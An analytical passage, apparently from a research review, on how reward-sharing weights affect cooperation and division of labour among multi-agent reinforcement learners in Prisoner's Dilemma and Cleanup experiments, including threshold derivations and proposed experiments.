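The two formulas also show how much self-focus an agent can have before cooperation stops paying. Consider an agent whose credo is divided between itself and one group of m agents that includes it, either its team or the whole population. Cooperating with a member of that group pays as long as

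$$\psi < \frac{b-c}{b-c+mc}$$

With b = 5 and c = 1, an agent in a team of five can have a self-focus of up to 4/9 (0.44) and still gain by helping teammates. If it shares rewards with a population of 25 instead, the limit falls to 4/29 (0.14). This is because the agent's share of the group's net gain shrinks as the group grows, while the full cost of helping still counts through its self-focus.

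| Cost c (b = 5) | Limit towards teammates, n = 5 | Limit under system-focus, N = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The lowest self-focus above zero that Radke and colleagues tested was 0.2. At that level, mixing in system-focus never makes cooperating more rewarding than defecting, while mixing in team-focus does so towards teammates if the cost is 1 or 2. This may help explain why they found more cooperation under high team-focus than under high system-focus when self-focus was 0.2 and the cost was 1. It can't be the whole explanation, since team-focus has this effect only towards teammates.

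With c = 1, an agent with no self-focus has a reason to cooperate with outsiders only if its system-focus is more than 1.25 times its team-focus, or above about 0.56. Of the 21 credos in the 2023 experiments, 11 give an agent a reason to cooperate with teammates, but only three give it a reason to cooperate with outsiders: (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.2, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). No credo with a self-focus of 0.2 or more gives an agent a reason to cooperate with outsiders.

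### The likeness to Hamilton's rule

These conditions have a simpler common form. An agent that cooperates gives its counterpart b and pays c itself, so cooperating pays if b times the weight it puts on the counterpart's reward exceeds c times the weight it puts on its own. If r is the first weight divided by the second, the condition is

$$rb > c$$

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology. William Hamilton showed in the 1960s that natural selection can favour costly help if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by its genetic relatedness to the helper (r), exceeds the cost. For a purely team-focused agent, r is 1 for teammates and 0 for outsiders. If the agent can't tell them apart, r averages ν, and the rule becomes the corrected condition νb > c. The published analysis treats agents like animals that cannot recognise their kin, but the agents in the experiments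 can recognise their teammates perfectly.

Under this rule, with b = 5 and c = 1, an agent does better by cooperating as long as it values its own reward less than five times as much as its counterpart's. An agent with the mixed credo (0.2, 0, 0.8) values its own reward about seven times as much in a population of 25, so it does better by defecting. In a population of six, the ratio falls to two and a half, and it does better by cooperating.

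Radke and colleagues compare the cooperation they saw among teammates to kin selection, and the comparison works well there. But it also predicts that agents will defect against outsiders, and in many of their experiments agents cooperated with them. A designer can also set a credo freely, unlike relatedness, which comes from shared ancestry. And Hamilton's rule concerns which traits spread over generations, while rb > c here only identifies the move with the higher reward, which a learner may fail to find.

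### Other measures of the same threshold

Well before the credo experiments, game theorists had measured how much concern for others a dilemma requires. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction α of everyone's total reward to each player's own reward. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total is also a Nash equilibrium. They calculate it by comparing what a player gains by deviating from that outcome with what the group loses. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains c and the total falls by b − c, so the selfishness level is c/(b − c), which is 0.25 when b = 5 and c = 1.

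*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* defines the self-interest level as the largest share of their own reward that players can keep while cooperation remains their better move whatever the others do. For a pair, the level is b/(b + c), where b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. With c = 1, it is 0.75 for b = 3 and 0.83 for b = 5. This test is stricter than Apt and Schäfer's, which requires cooperation to be best only in one equilibrium. The two tests agree in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the gain from defecting doesn't depend on what the other player does.

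In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), the threshold for an altruistic trait works out to c/(b + c), or one sixth. If that trait is the weight a player puts on the other's payoff, and the rest goes on its own, the ratio of own weight to other weight is again five to one.

The measures can be converted into credo. The figures below use both scales for the Waterloo game with b = 5 and c = 1, where each act of cooperation benefits one counterpart.

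| Measure | Pair | Team of 5, towards teammates | Population of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness level α | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Largest share of own reward kept | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Largest self-focus | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

All nine figures describe the same limit, at which an agent values its own reward five times as much as another agent's. They look different because α is a fraction of the total reward, while credo is defined using averages, which depend on group size.

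Large populations don't always require nearly selfless agents, because the number of agents that benefit from each act also matters. In Apt and Schäfer's Prisoner's Dilemma for n players, a cooperator loses c once and gives b to every other player. The selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c), so the dilemma becomes milder as the group grows. With 25 players, b = 5 and c = 1, the level is 1/119, and agents that mix self-focus and system-focus could have a self-focus of up to 0.83. The limit is 0.14 in the Waterloo game, where only one agent benefits at a time.

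Sharing reward with the right agents also helps. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* describes a three-player game in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives 3 to one particular neighbour. If players must share equally with both others, they can keep at most three fifths of their reward for cooperation to pay. If each shares only with the player whose help it needs, they can keep three quarters. Teams similarly concentrate sharing on a few agents, which is why teammates still cooperate when they are highly self-focused. But a Waterloo agent also meets outsiders, who receive none of its reward unless it has some system-focus.

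In some games, no degree of partial sharing is enough. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for their version of the tragedy of the commons, where players choose how much of a shared resource to use. When use of the resource maximizes the total payoff, a player that takes slightly more gains roughly in proportion to the extra amount, while the total payoff hardly falls. The player's gain can therefore be arbitrarily large compared with the group's loss, so any self-focus gives players a reason to overuse the resource, though perhaps only slightly. The Prisoner's Dilemma has definite limits partly because its players have only two moves.

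### Estimating the limit in games that agents must learn

In Cleanup and similar games, nobody can write down the payoffs of cooperating and defecting, so Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level by training agents. They start with one PPO agent, add others until the game is full, and train them all on their own rewards. They then make the agents share more and more of their rewards, and look for the largest share an agent can keep while the group still earns about as much as it does at the best setting. The test is demanding because the agents have to unlearn selfish habits.

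With seven agents and five training runs, the estimates are:

| Game | Largest share of own reward kept | Own reward relative to another's | Equivalent self-focus without teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.25–0.29 | 2 to 2.5 times | 0.13–0.18 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.29–0.33 | 2.5 to 3 times | 0.18–0.22 |

The last column is a conversion into credo and is not in the paper. By this measure, both games are harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, where an agent can value its own reward up to five times as much as another's and still cooperate. They are closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the benefit is two or three times the cost.

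The estimate for Commons Harvest is firmer than the one for Clean Up. In Commons Harvest, the group's earnings fell sharply, from 540 when agents kept 29 per cent of their reward to 295 when they kept 33 per cent. In Clean Up, earnings fell gradually, from 4,613 at 25 per cent to 4,173 at 29 per cent and 3,646 at 33 per cent. Willis and colleagues treat 29 per cent as too much in Clean Up because the difference from the best result has a p-value of 0.06 and they set the limit at 0.1. With the more common limit of 0.05, the two games would have the same estimate.

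The estimates also depend on where training starts. Agents that had first learned each game alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, reached cooperation even when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, though they took longer. The standard of comparison is also the best result that the agents learned, which can be well below what is possible. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared enough to cooperate still collected fewer apples in total than one trained agent did alone, so all seven would have earned more if six had stayed out of the way and shared what the seventh picked.

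## Cooperation with outsiders in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments

A purely team-focused agent earns more by helping teammates and less by helping outsiders. If it learned the value of its moves correctly, it would cooperate within its team and defect against everyone else. In many of the Waterloo experiments, however, agents cooperated with everyone. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 show fairly well when this happens but reveal much less about why. Radke and colleagues offer a one-sentence hypothesis, but neither it nor the main alternatives have been tested.

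### Thirty agents in six team structures

In 2022, Radke and colleagues compared their six team structures with a single team of all 30 agents (1/30) and with 30 agents on their own (30/1). The cost of cooperating was 1 and the benefit was 2, 5 or 10. They ran every combination five times, for a million episodes each time.

In each episode, every agent draws one counterpart, from any team with equal probability, and can also be drawn by others. Each agent therefore plays two games per episode on average, whatever the team structure. This matters because agents that played more games would also get more practice. The published proof adds probabilities that it should multiply, but its conclusion still holds because the teams are the same size, so every agent is equally likely to be drawn.

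The main measure was the mean reward over the last quarter of the episodes. With a benefit of 5 or 10, agents in all six team structures earned about as much as those in the single team of 30. Only the agents on their own did badly. Cooperation within teams cannot explain this, because agents in most structures rarely meet a teammate. The table shows what agents would earn per game if they helped only teammates and never explored. These figures are calculated from the payoffs and are not in the paper.

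| Team structure | b = 2 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/15 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| 3/10 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| 5/6 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 6/5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 10/3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 15/2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Everyone helps everyone | 1 | 4 | 9 |

To come close to the last row, agents in fifteen teams of two must have cooperated with outsiders in most of their games.

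With a benefit of 2, the reward depended on the team structure. Radke and colleagues say that it followed the incentives in their published condition, which favours defection more strongly as the number of teams grows. But the first column of the table also falls as the number of teams grows, so agents that helped only their teammates would produce a similar trend.

The learning curves for five teams of six show that agents cooperated with teammates almost at once, whether the benefit was 2 or 5. They learned to defect against outsiders when the benefit was 2, as expected from their incentives, but to cooperate with them when it was 5. Radke and colleagues report similar behaviour in the other team structures when the benefit was 5 or 10.

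Helping an outsider lowers a team-focused agent's reward by c/n, or a sixth of a point in a team of six, whatever the benefit b. The agent's best move therefore doesn't depend on b, yet raising b from 2 to 5 changed what the agents did. Any explanation of their behavior has to account for this effect.

### Twenty-one credos in nine environments

In the 2023 credo study, Radke and colleagues trained 25 agents in five teams of five, again for a million episodes with five runs per setting. At the lowest ν, 94 per cent of an agent's games were with outsiders.

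The first experiments used a cost of 1 and ν of 0.2. Fully self-focused agents learned to defect against everyone, and fully system-focused agents learned to cooperate with everyone. Fully team-focused agents soon cooperated with their teammates, and almost all of them learned to cooperate with outsiders at the same time. In his thesis, Radke adds that only one agent out of 125 (five runs of 25) learned to defect against outsiders, which he attributes to its random starting point. The others kept cooperating despite that agent's defection. So agents in this setting can learn to defect against outsiders, which earns a higher reward, but they rarely did.

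Radke and colleagues then tested 21 credos in each of the nine environments. Fully team-focused agents learned to cooperate in five of them, including the one just described. The text does not list the five, and the accompanying chart shows cooperation rates as shades of colour. Cooperation declined as the cost rose, so the five are probably the three environments with a cost of 1 and two of those with a cost of 2. Cooperating with everyone gives at least as high an average payoff as defecting against everyone in only three of the nine environments. In at least two of the five, therefore, agents cooperated even though defecting against everyone would have given them a higher average payoff.

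Agents also cooperated when they were somewhat selfish. With a cost of 1 and a self-focus of 0.2, they cooperated more if the rest of their credo was mostly team-focus than if it was mostly system-focus. Yet mostly team-focused agents have less incentive to help outsiders, because doing so reduces their reward more. The finding fits the idea that games with teammates somehow encourage cooperation with outsiders. It is weak evidence, though, because the comparison does not separate games with teammates from games with outsiders, and more cooperation among teammates would also raise the overall rate.

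### Two teams of growing size

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, varied the size of two teams, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, and ran each team size 20 times. Agents with no teammates learned to defect. A single teammate was enough to produce high cooperation and high reward, even though agents met that teammate in only about 3 per cent of their games. Adding more teammates eventually lowered the mean reward, which fell to about 2 with 30 agents per team, half of what universal cooperation brings.

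A mean reward of 2 implies that agents cooperated in about half of their moves. Radke and colleagues also measured the gap between the values that agents assigned to cooperating with outsiders and to defecting against them. The gap was large in teams of two and small in teams of 30, which suggests that agents in the largest teams were close to indifferent between the two actions, rather than that half of them always cooperated. The researchers describe the play of these teams as random.

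Radke and colleagues also measured the shape of each network's loss surface, meaning how sharply its error changes when its weights change. The surface was steepest for teams of two and five, and flatter for larger teams and for agents on their own. They argue that a flat surface makes it harder for training to settle on a policy. This may help explain why large teams don't settle on one, but it doesn't explain why small teams settle on cooperation with outsiders when defection is the better move.

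The description of the set-up contains two contradictions. The paper gives ν as 97 per cent, although it says elsewhere that agents meet their teammate 3 per cent of the time. It also says that outsiders are 16 times as likely as teammates, which implies a chance of about 6 per cent of meeting a teammate, as in the credo study. Both 3 and 6 per cent are low, so this discrepancy doesn't change the main point. The population size is a bigger problem. The paper gives it as 30 agents, but two teams of 30 would have 60 agents, and two teams of two would have only four. If those two teams of two were the whole population, cooperation spread from a pair of teammates to only two outsiders. The 2022 result for fifteen teams of two is therefore better evidence that cooperation can spread through a large population.

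The near-random play with two teams of 30 differs from the cooperation of a single team of 30 in 2022, probably because the agents met different partners. On a single team, every game is with a teammate, and helping raises an agent's reward by 4/30, or 0.13. With two teams, nearly every game is with an outsider, and helping lowers the agent's reward by 1/30, or 0.03.

### Reciprocity does not explain it

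Radke and colleagues suggest that cooperation between teams may be comparable to direct reciprocity in humans, where people help those who have helped them. Their agents cannot reciprocate in this way, because when they choose, they see only a team label and have no record of earlier games.

An agent also cannot expect to gain later from cooperating, because its move does not influence whom it meets next. With 30 teams of one, agents still defected even though the label identified the individual counterpart.

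Teams also influence each other more slowly, as agents learn. If the members of team A begin to defect against team B, the agents on team B earn less when they cooperate with A and may gradually stop. This takes many episodes and affects every member of A alike, so an individual member gets no signal that its own move contributed. The influence may still matter for how the population learns, even though no agent takes account of it.

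### A habit carried over from teammates

Radke and colleagues propose two causes: sharing makes rewards less variable, and games with teammates give "a strong positive feedback signal favoring cooperation". In the 2022 and team-size studies, they also describe agents as adapting the way they treat teammates for use with outsiders. The agents can tell teammates from outsiders, but each agent uses one network to evaluate games with every team.

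Based on the published layer sizes, an agent's network has about 42,000 weights when there are five teams, and only 200 of them belong to the input for any one team. When an agent learns that helping teammates increases its reward, training therefore changes many weights that also determine the value it assigns to helping outsiders. The agent may start to cooperate with outsiders before it has learned anything reliable about them.

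This account explains why the benefit b matters. An agent gains (b − c)/n by helping a teammate and loses c/n by helping an outsider. With a benefit of 2, the gain and the loss are equal. With a benefit of 5, the gain is four times the loss, and with 10 it is nine times. The incentive to cooperate from games with teammates grows with b, while the incentive to defect from games with outsiders stays the same.

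But a habit should fade if it keeps losing the agent points. In fifteen teams of two with a benefit of 5, an agent meets its teammate in one game in fifteen, so an agent that cooperated with everyone would lose a third of a point per game on average. In the team-size study, where an agent in a team of two meets its teammate in 3 per cent of games, the average loss is larger, at 0.43. A network that mixed up the labels completely and learned only from the average game would learn to defect in both cases, but the agents cooperated.

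The network could also distinguish the groups, since agents with the same design learned to help teammates and defect against outsiders when the benefit was 2. Carry-over may well explain how cooperation with outsiders begins, but it doesn't explain on its own why that cooperation lasted until the end of a million episodes.

### A loss too small to notice

Perhaps the agents keep cooperating with outsiders because they never detect the loss. In a team of five, helping an outsider lowers an agent's reward by only 0.2, which may be hard to detect because the reward also depends on the moves of its teammates and of everyone they play.

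Sharing rewards within a team lowers their variance, but it also lowers the gain from defecting against outsiders. If everyone moves at random, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, a lone agent's reward for a given move has a standard deviation of 2.5, and defecting earns it 1 more than cooperating. In a team of five, the standard deviation falls to about 1.1, but the gain from defecting falls to 0.2. The gain shrinks more than the noise, so by this rough calculation, which treats the games as independent, sharing makes the better move against outsiders harder to identify.

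A learner that averages its experience properly would still detect the loss within two million games, despite the chance variation in reward. At that level of noise, about 260 games with each move would reveal a difference of 0.2 fairly reliably. An agent that defects in only one per cent of two million games still defects 20,000 times, including about 4,000 times against each of the other four teams.

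A neural network may not average so precisely. If everyone cooperates and earns 4 per game, a discount factor of 0.99 puts the long-run value of either move near 400. The 0.2 that an agent gains by defecting is then 0.05 per cent of the value the network has to estimate, so a small error could reverse the ranking of the two moves. It is unclear whether this applies, because the records Radke and colleagues describe do not include the next counterpart's team, which the usual update needs to count future reward. If the agents learned only immediate rewards, a difference of 0.2 would be much easier to detect.

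Team size raises a stronger objection to the idea that agents cooperated because the loss from helping an outsider was hard to notice. That loss is half a point in a team of two and a thirtieth of a point in a team of 30, so the largest teams should cooperate most. In the team-size study, they cooperated less than teams of two. An agent that cannot tell which move is better also has no reason to prefer either. Noise therefore fits the near-random play of the largest teams, but not the behaviour of small teams, whose agents clearly preferred to cooperate because their estimates consistently erred in favour of cooperation.

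### Agents that change together

When all the agents learn at the same time, they can make a consistent error. Suppose a population goes through periods of more and less cooperation, and an agent's behavior follows the population's. Most of the agent's records of cooperation then come from periods when others were cooperating too, while more of its records of defection come from periods when others cooperated less. If it compares the two sets of records, cooperation can look better than it is.

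Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed this kind of error, which they call spontaneous coupling, in two selfish Q-learners with no memory of past moves. While both learners cooperate, each has a high estimate for cooperation. Through occasional exploration, one learner finds that defecting against a cooperator yields an even higher reward and switches, and the other soon follows. Once both defect, their estimates for defection drop quickly. Their estimates for cooperation remain high because they rarely try it during this phase, so they soon return to cooperating.

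In Banchio and Mantegazza's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can each invest two dollars in a fund that multiplies the money by g and pays each player half. Here the benefit b is g and the cost c is 2 − g. For learners that start with identical estimates, the cooperative state exists if they explore with a probability below 1 − √(c/b). With a cost of 1, this limit is about 0.29 for a benefit of 2, 0.55 for 5 and 0.68 for 10. Here, too, the benefit affects what agents learn but not which move is better. By Banchio and Mantegazza's formula, a pair with a benefit of 5 that explores one time in ten would favour cooperation more than 98 per cent of the time if its starting estimates are favourable. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) extends the simulations to pairs that explore at different rates.

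None of these models includes teams, but sharing reward should make the error more likely. Take a team-focused agent that plays only outsiders. Suppose that the other agents were more cooperative, by a margin d, at the times when it cooperated than at the times when it defected. Its own cooperation cost it c/n. But in good times outsiders also helped its teammates more, and it received a share of that too. Cooperation then looks better in its records if

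$$d > \frac{c}{nb-(n-1)c}$$

The next table gives this margin in percentage points for a cost of 1. The formula and the figures are not in any of the papers.

| Team size | b = 2 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 33 | 11 | 5 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 15 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

With a benefit of 5, an agent in a team of six needs a coincidence of 4 points for cooperation to look better than defection, while a selfish agent needs 20. With a benefit of 2, the agent in a team of six needs 14. This matches the experiment, where agents in teams of six helped outsiders at a benefit of 5 but not at 2.

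The margin alone does not explain which agents cooperated. Selfish agents with a benefit of 10 need a margin of 10 points and learned to defect, while agents in teams of two with a benefit of 5 need 11 points and cooperated. The obvious difference is that the agents in pairs had a teammate with whom cooperation raised their reward. The agents without teammates in the team-size study raise a similar doubt. They defected, yet if there were only two of them, they were in nearly the same position as the learners of Banchio and Mantegazza. Different starting estimates may be the reason. The learners in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations began with estimates above anything they could earn, while a new neural network's estimates usually start near zero.

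These results suggest that games with teammates raise the estimated value of cooperation early on, as optimistic starting values do for a selfish pair, and that shared reward and simultaneous learning then keep that estimate too high. This combined explanation fits the experiments better than either one alone, but it is still a hypothesis.

Spontaneous coupling also has a weakness as an explanation. Once everyone cooperates steadily, there are no more bad times, and an agent that explores learns what defection really earns. The explanation therefore predicts repeated lapses into defection. Radke and colleagues describe the cooperation as stable, though their curves average over 2,000 episodes and could hide short lapses. Old records could also keep agents' estimates of what defection earns wrong. If agents explore less as training goes on, many of their examples of defection date from the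 beginning, when the others cooperated only about half the time. How long this effect lasts depends on how many old records an agent keeps and how its exploration changes, neither of which the papers report.

### Learners that remember the last round

Other studies have found cooperation between Q-learners that can see what happened in the previous round. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied two such agents in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. One of their two sets of payoffs equals the Waterloo game's payoffs for a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, divided by four.

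With this memory, at most three pairs of strategies are stable: constant defection, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Agents using win-stay, lose-shift cooperate again after both have defected, so they can recover from mistakes. For the Waterloo payoffs, this strategy is stable if the discount factor exceeds 0.25/(1 − ε)², where ε is the exploration rate. The threshold is about 0.31 when agents explore one time in ten.

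Barfuss and Meylahn then asked how often agents learn win-stay, lose-shift. Without random fluctuations in learning, at most 40 to 50 per cent of starting points led to it. With fluctuations, the share rose to more than 80 per cent. They suggest that chance disturbs the other two pairs of strategies more easily, so agents that leave those pairs tend to settle on win-stay, lose-shift.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can converge to the same strategy, which the paper calls Pavlov. Deep Q-learning showed similar behaviour in experiments, so the result seems relevant to the Waterloo agents, which also use deep Q-learning.

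The difference in memory is decisive, however, because in both studies defecting changes what the other agent does next, so cooperation can be the better move for an agent that values future reward. Random fluctuations help agents find a cooperative arrangement that is already stable. A team-focused Waterloo agent has no such arrangement with outsiders, because its counterpart cannot respond to its last move. Its discount factor of 0.99, though far above 0.31, therefore gives it no reason to cooperate. Both studies also involve two players that meet every round, while the Waterloo agents play many different counterparts.

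Banchio and Mantegazza's learners are closer to the Waterloo agents, since they too have no memory and cooperate without a strategic reason. But there are only two of them, and they are selfish and store one number for each move instead of training a network on old records. Russell and colleagues' 2026 proof that cooperation always declines among memoryless learners covers only selfish agents that use a policy-gradient method, so it does not settle the matter either.

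### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The carry-over and simultaneous-change explanations predict different results if the experiment is altered. The predictions below are for small teams with a benefit of 5, where agents cooperated with outsiders.

| Change to the experiment | If a habit carries over from teammates | If agents change together |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent uses a separate network for each team label | Agents defect against outsiders | Cooperation can continue |
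| Teammates share reward but never play each other | Agents defect against outsiders | Cooperation can continue |
| One new agent learns among agents that always cooperate | It cooperates with outsiders, at least for a while | It soon learns to defect against outsiders |
| After each game, the agent updates its estimates for both moves | Cooperation can continue | Agents defect against outsiders |

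A separate value table for each label would be simpler than separate networks. But tables would also remove the networks' approximation errors, so if cooperation disappeared, it would be unclear whether separating the labels or removing those errors was responsible. Running both versions would show whether the errors matter.

The last row uses Banchio and Mantegazza's result that spontaneous coupling disappears when a learner updates its estimates for all its moves at the same speed. An experimenter can easily arrange this in the Prisoner's Dilemma by calculating what the agent would have earned with the other move. If the combined explanation is right, each of the four changes should weaken cooperation with outsiders, and separate networks should do so mainly early in training.

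*Learned Collusion* (2023) also suggests a way to measure the error. It considers learners that add a fixed correction to their Q-values, because Q-values can misstate the benefit of a move. Researchers could add a growing bonus to the value of defecting against outsiders and record the bonus at which agents switch to defection. In a team of five, defection is actually worth 0.2 more than cooperation, so a switch at a bonus of 0.1 would mean that agents overrate cooperation by about 0.3.

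Longer runs would also help show whether cooperation with outsiders lasts. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) describes cooperation between Q-learners that is only transient. A million episodes is a long time in such a simple game, but the agents might still have learned to defect against outsiders with more training.

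## Division of labour in the Cleanup game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no arrangement can beat full common interest, because agents that share all rewards learn to cooperate in every game, which earns the maximum possible reward. In Cleanup, however, six agents with full common interest earned about a quarter less than they did with the best credo. They had no reason to defect and did not, but typically four of them cleaned the river when two would have been enough, which left only two to pick apples.

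### The rules of the game

Half of the Cleanup map is a river and the other half is an orchard. An agent earns a reward of 1 by stepping onto an apple. Waste builds up in the river, and apples grow only if agents clear it with a cleaning beam. Cleaning earns no reward, and the beam has a short range, so a cleaner has to leave the orchard. Agents can also fire a beam that punishes others, but the Waterloo agents rarely used it. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

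No apples grow while waste covers 40 per cent of the river or more. If a smaller share w of the river is dirty, each spot in the orchard produces an apple at each step with probability

$$p = 0.05\left(1 - \frac{w}{0.4}\right)$$

The chance is 5 per cent when the river is clean and 2.5 per cent when waste covers a fifth of it.

The rule for waste is less clear. Radke and colleagues write that once waste covers less than 40 per cent of the river, it returns to each clean cell with a probability of 50 per cent per step. Taken literally, this would make cleaning nearly hopeless, because about half the clean cells would be dirty again one step later. They probably mean that one cell becomes dirty with that probability per step, as in Guo and colleagues' version of the game. Agents would then have to clean about one cell every two steps to keep up.

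People who play Cleanup face the same conflict as the agents. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), participants who contributed more than others in their group earned less, but groups that contributed more ate more apples.

In Cleanup, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, more cooperation is not always better. If all six agents clean, the orchard fills with apples that nobody eats. Beyond some point, another cleaner adds fewer apples than it could have picked instead. A population can therefore fail because too few agents clean or because too many do.

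### Teams against full sharing

In 2022, Radke and colleagues trained six PPO agents under four team structures, with eight runs of each. In Cleanup, two teams of three and three teams of two earned about the same, and both earned more than one team of six, in which every agent works for everyone's reward. Earlier work had found that agents earned the most under this full common interest. The 2023 credo study tested three teams of two again, as the credo (0, 1, 0), and their mean population reward was at least 30 per cent higher than under full common interest.

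Agents' roles differed in the same way. The single team of six most often split into four cleaners and two pickers, though two of the eight runs ended with three of each. In both 2/3 and 3/2, agents tended to split into two cleaners and four pickers, the most productive division in the study. Teams of two reached this division slightly sooner than teams of three.

Agents without teammates cleaned too little. In the run that Radke and colleagues describe, one agent cleaned while five free-rode on its work, and few apples grew.

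Two cleaners and four pickers remained the best division, and 2/3 and 3/2 still earned the most, when the waste threshold was lowered from 40 to 20 per cent and maximum apple growth rates of 2.5, 10 and 20 per cent were tried. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one growth rate, but these checks don't cover other maps, population sizes or learning algorithms.

### Who cleans under each credo

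In 2023, Radke and colleagues kept the six agents in three teams of two and tested 21 credos, again with eight runs each. They measured the mean population reward over the last quarter of training and described the roles for four credos:

| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Mean population reward | Cleaners | Pickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 230.3 | Four | Two, with over 700 apples each |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 305.5 | Two | Four, with about 600 each |
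| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 299.4 | Two, on different teams | Four, with about 600 each |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 249.8 | One, plus one part of the time | Four main pickers, with just over 400 each |

With the credo (0.4, 0.6, 0), only one team divided into a cleaner and a picker. On another team, one agent picked apples while its teammate did some cleaning but also tried to pick. On the third, neither agent committed to cleaning. The river stayed too dirty to grow enough apples for all the pickers. Too many agents were free-riding, as in the ordinary social dilemma, but the population still earned 8 per cent more than it did under full common interest.

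A rough calculation shows why more sharing keeps cleaners at work. Suppose two agents on different teams clean and the other four pick equal numbers of apples. If one cleaner switches to picking, the harvest shrinks, but the former cleaner has apples of its own. Whether it gains depends on how much of the harvest remains with only one cleaner. The thresholds below follow from the credo weights and are not in the paper.

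| Credo | A cleaner gains by quitting if the harvest stays above |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0% of its former size |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 38% |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 50% |
| (0, 1, 0) | 63% |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 77% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 100% |

The agents' behaviour fits these incentives if one cleaner can sustain between 38 and 50 per cent of the harvest. In that range, an agent with the credo (0.4, 0.6, 0) gains by quitting cleaning, while one with (0.2, 0.8, 0) does better to keep cleaning.

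By this measure, full common interest should produce the most reliable cleaners, and it does. But it gives agents little reason to leave the river when there are already enough cleaners. If four agents clean and two pick 700 apples each, every agent's reward is 233 under full common interest. If one cleaner then moves to the orchard and all three pickers collect 600 each, its reward rises to 300, a gain of 67. With the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8), the same move raises its reward from 187 to 360, a gain of 173. A little self-focus makes picking much more attractive to a surplus cleaner, while the large system-focus still rewards the two cleaners that the river needs.

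### A failure of coordination

Agents with full common interest have no conflicting incentives, but they still fail to find the division of labour that would be best for all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the puzzle was instead why team-focused agents helped outsiders at a loss to themselves. The two results need different explanations, although both are sometimes described as teams producing "globally beneficial" behaviour.

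Radke and colleagues call the division into four cleaners and two pickers a local minimum. They argue that the cleaners receive so much reward from the two pickers that they lose any incentive to pick apples themselves. This explanation is incomplete, because reward that an agent receives whatever it does doesn't affect which of its actions is better. PPO also subtracts an estimate of the expected reward before it adjusts an agent's behaviour.

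The apple counts suggest that a single agent could end the trap by switching permanently from cleaning to picking. Two pickers with 700 apples each are eating on seven steps out of ten, so they are probably close to the most they can collect. Two cleaners can keep enough apples growing for four pickers to gather 600 each, so three cleaners should easily do the same for three pickers. The switch would then raise everyone's reward, including that of the agent that switched. If so, the agents' incentives already favour a better division, and the obstacle is how they learn.

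However, a learner changes jobs gradually, by trying a few different actions and keeping those that seem to help. A cleaner has to cross the map to reach an apple, and eating one raises its reward by only a sixth of a point, while the other pickers' apples keep adding to the same total. Radke and colleagues suspect that larger sharing groups make it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions earned the reward.

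The training schedule may also have kept agents in their early roles. The learning rate fell to a hundredth of its initial value over the first 20 million steps and stayed there for the remaining 140 million. Agents that had settled at the river by then could change their behaviour only slowly. All credos had the same schedule, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them, but a slower decline might have let more of the fully sharing populations change their early roles. Radke and colleagues do not report testing this.

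### How far the apple counts can be trusted

The roles in the 2023 study come from one run per credo, which Radke and colleagues chose because it showed the most common behaviour. They explain that agent 0 may clean in one run and pick in the next, so averaging each agent over all eight runs would hide the roles. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* avoids this problem by ranking the agents within each run by what they earned, then averaging across runs at each rank. The same method would show how often the agents in the 2023 study split into two cleaners and four pickers.

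Judging by the published mean rewards, the agents seem to have had four pickers less consistently than the examples imply. Sharing rewards doesn't change the population mean, so four pickers with 600 apples each should give a mean of 400 across the six agents. The reported means are 305.5 and 299.4. Under full common interest, by contrast, two pickers with 700 apples each would give a mean of 233, close to the reported 230.3.

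| Credo | Mean implied by the run shown | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 233 | 230.3 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 400 | 305.5 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 400 | 299.4 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 267 | 249.8 |

If four pickers collected everything in an average run with the credo (0.2, 0, 0.8), they picked about 458 apples each rather than 600, possibly because the other runs went worse. If every run with this credo had ended with either four pickers at 600 apples each or two at 700, only three or four of the eight runs could have reached the better division. The 600 may also describe the end of training, when the agents were at their best, while the reported mean covers the whole last quarter. Punishment could lower the mean too, but the agents rarely punished.

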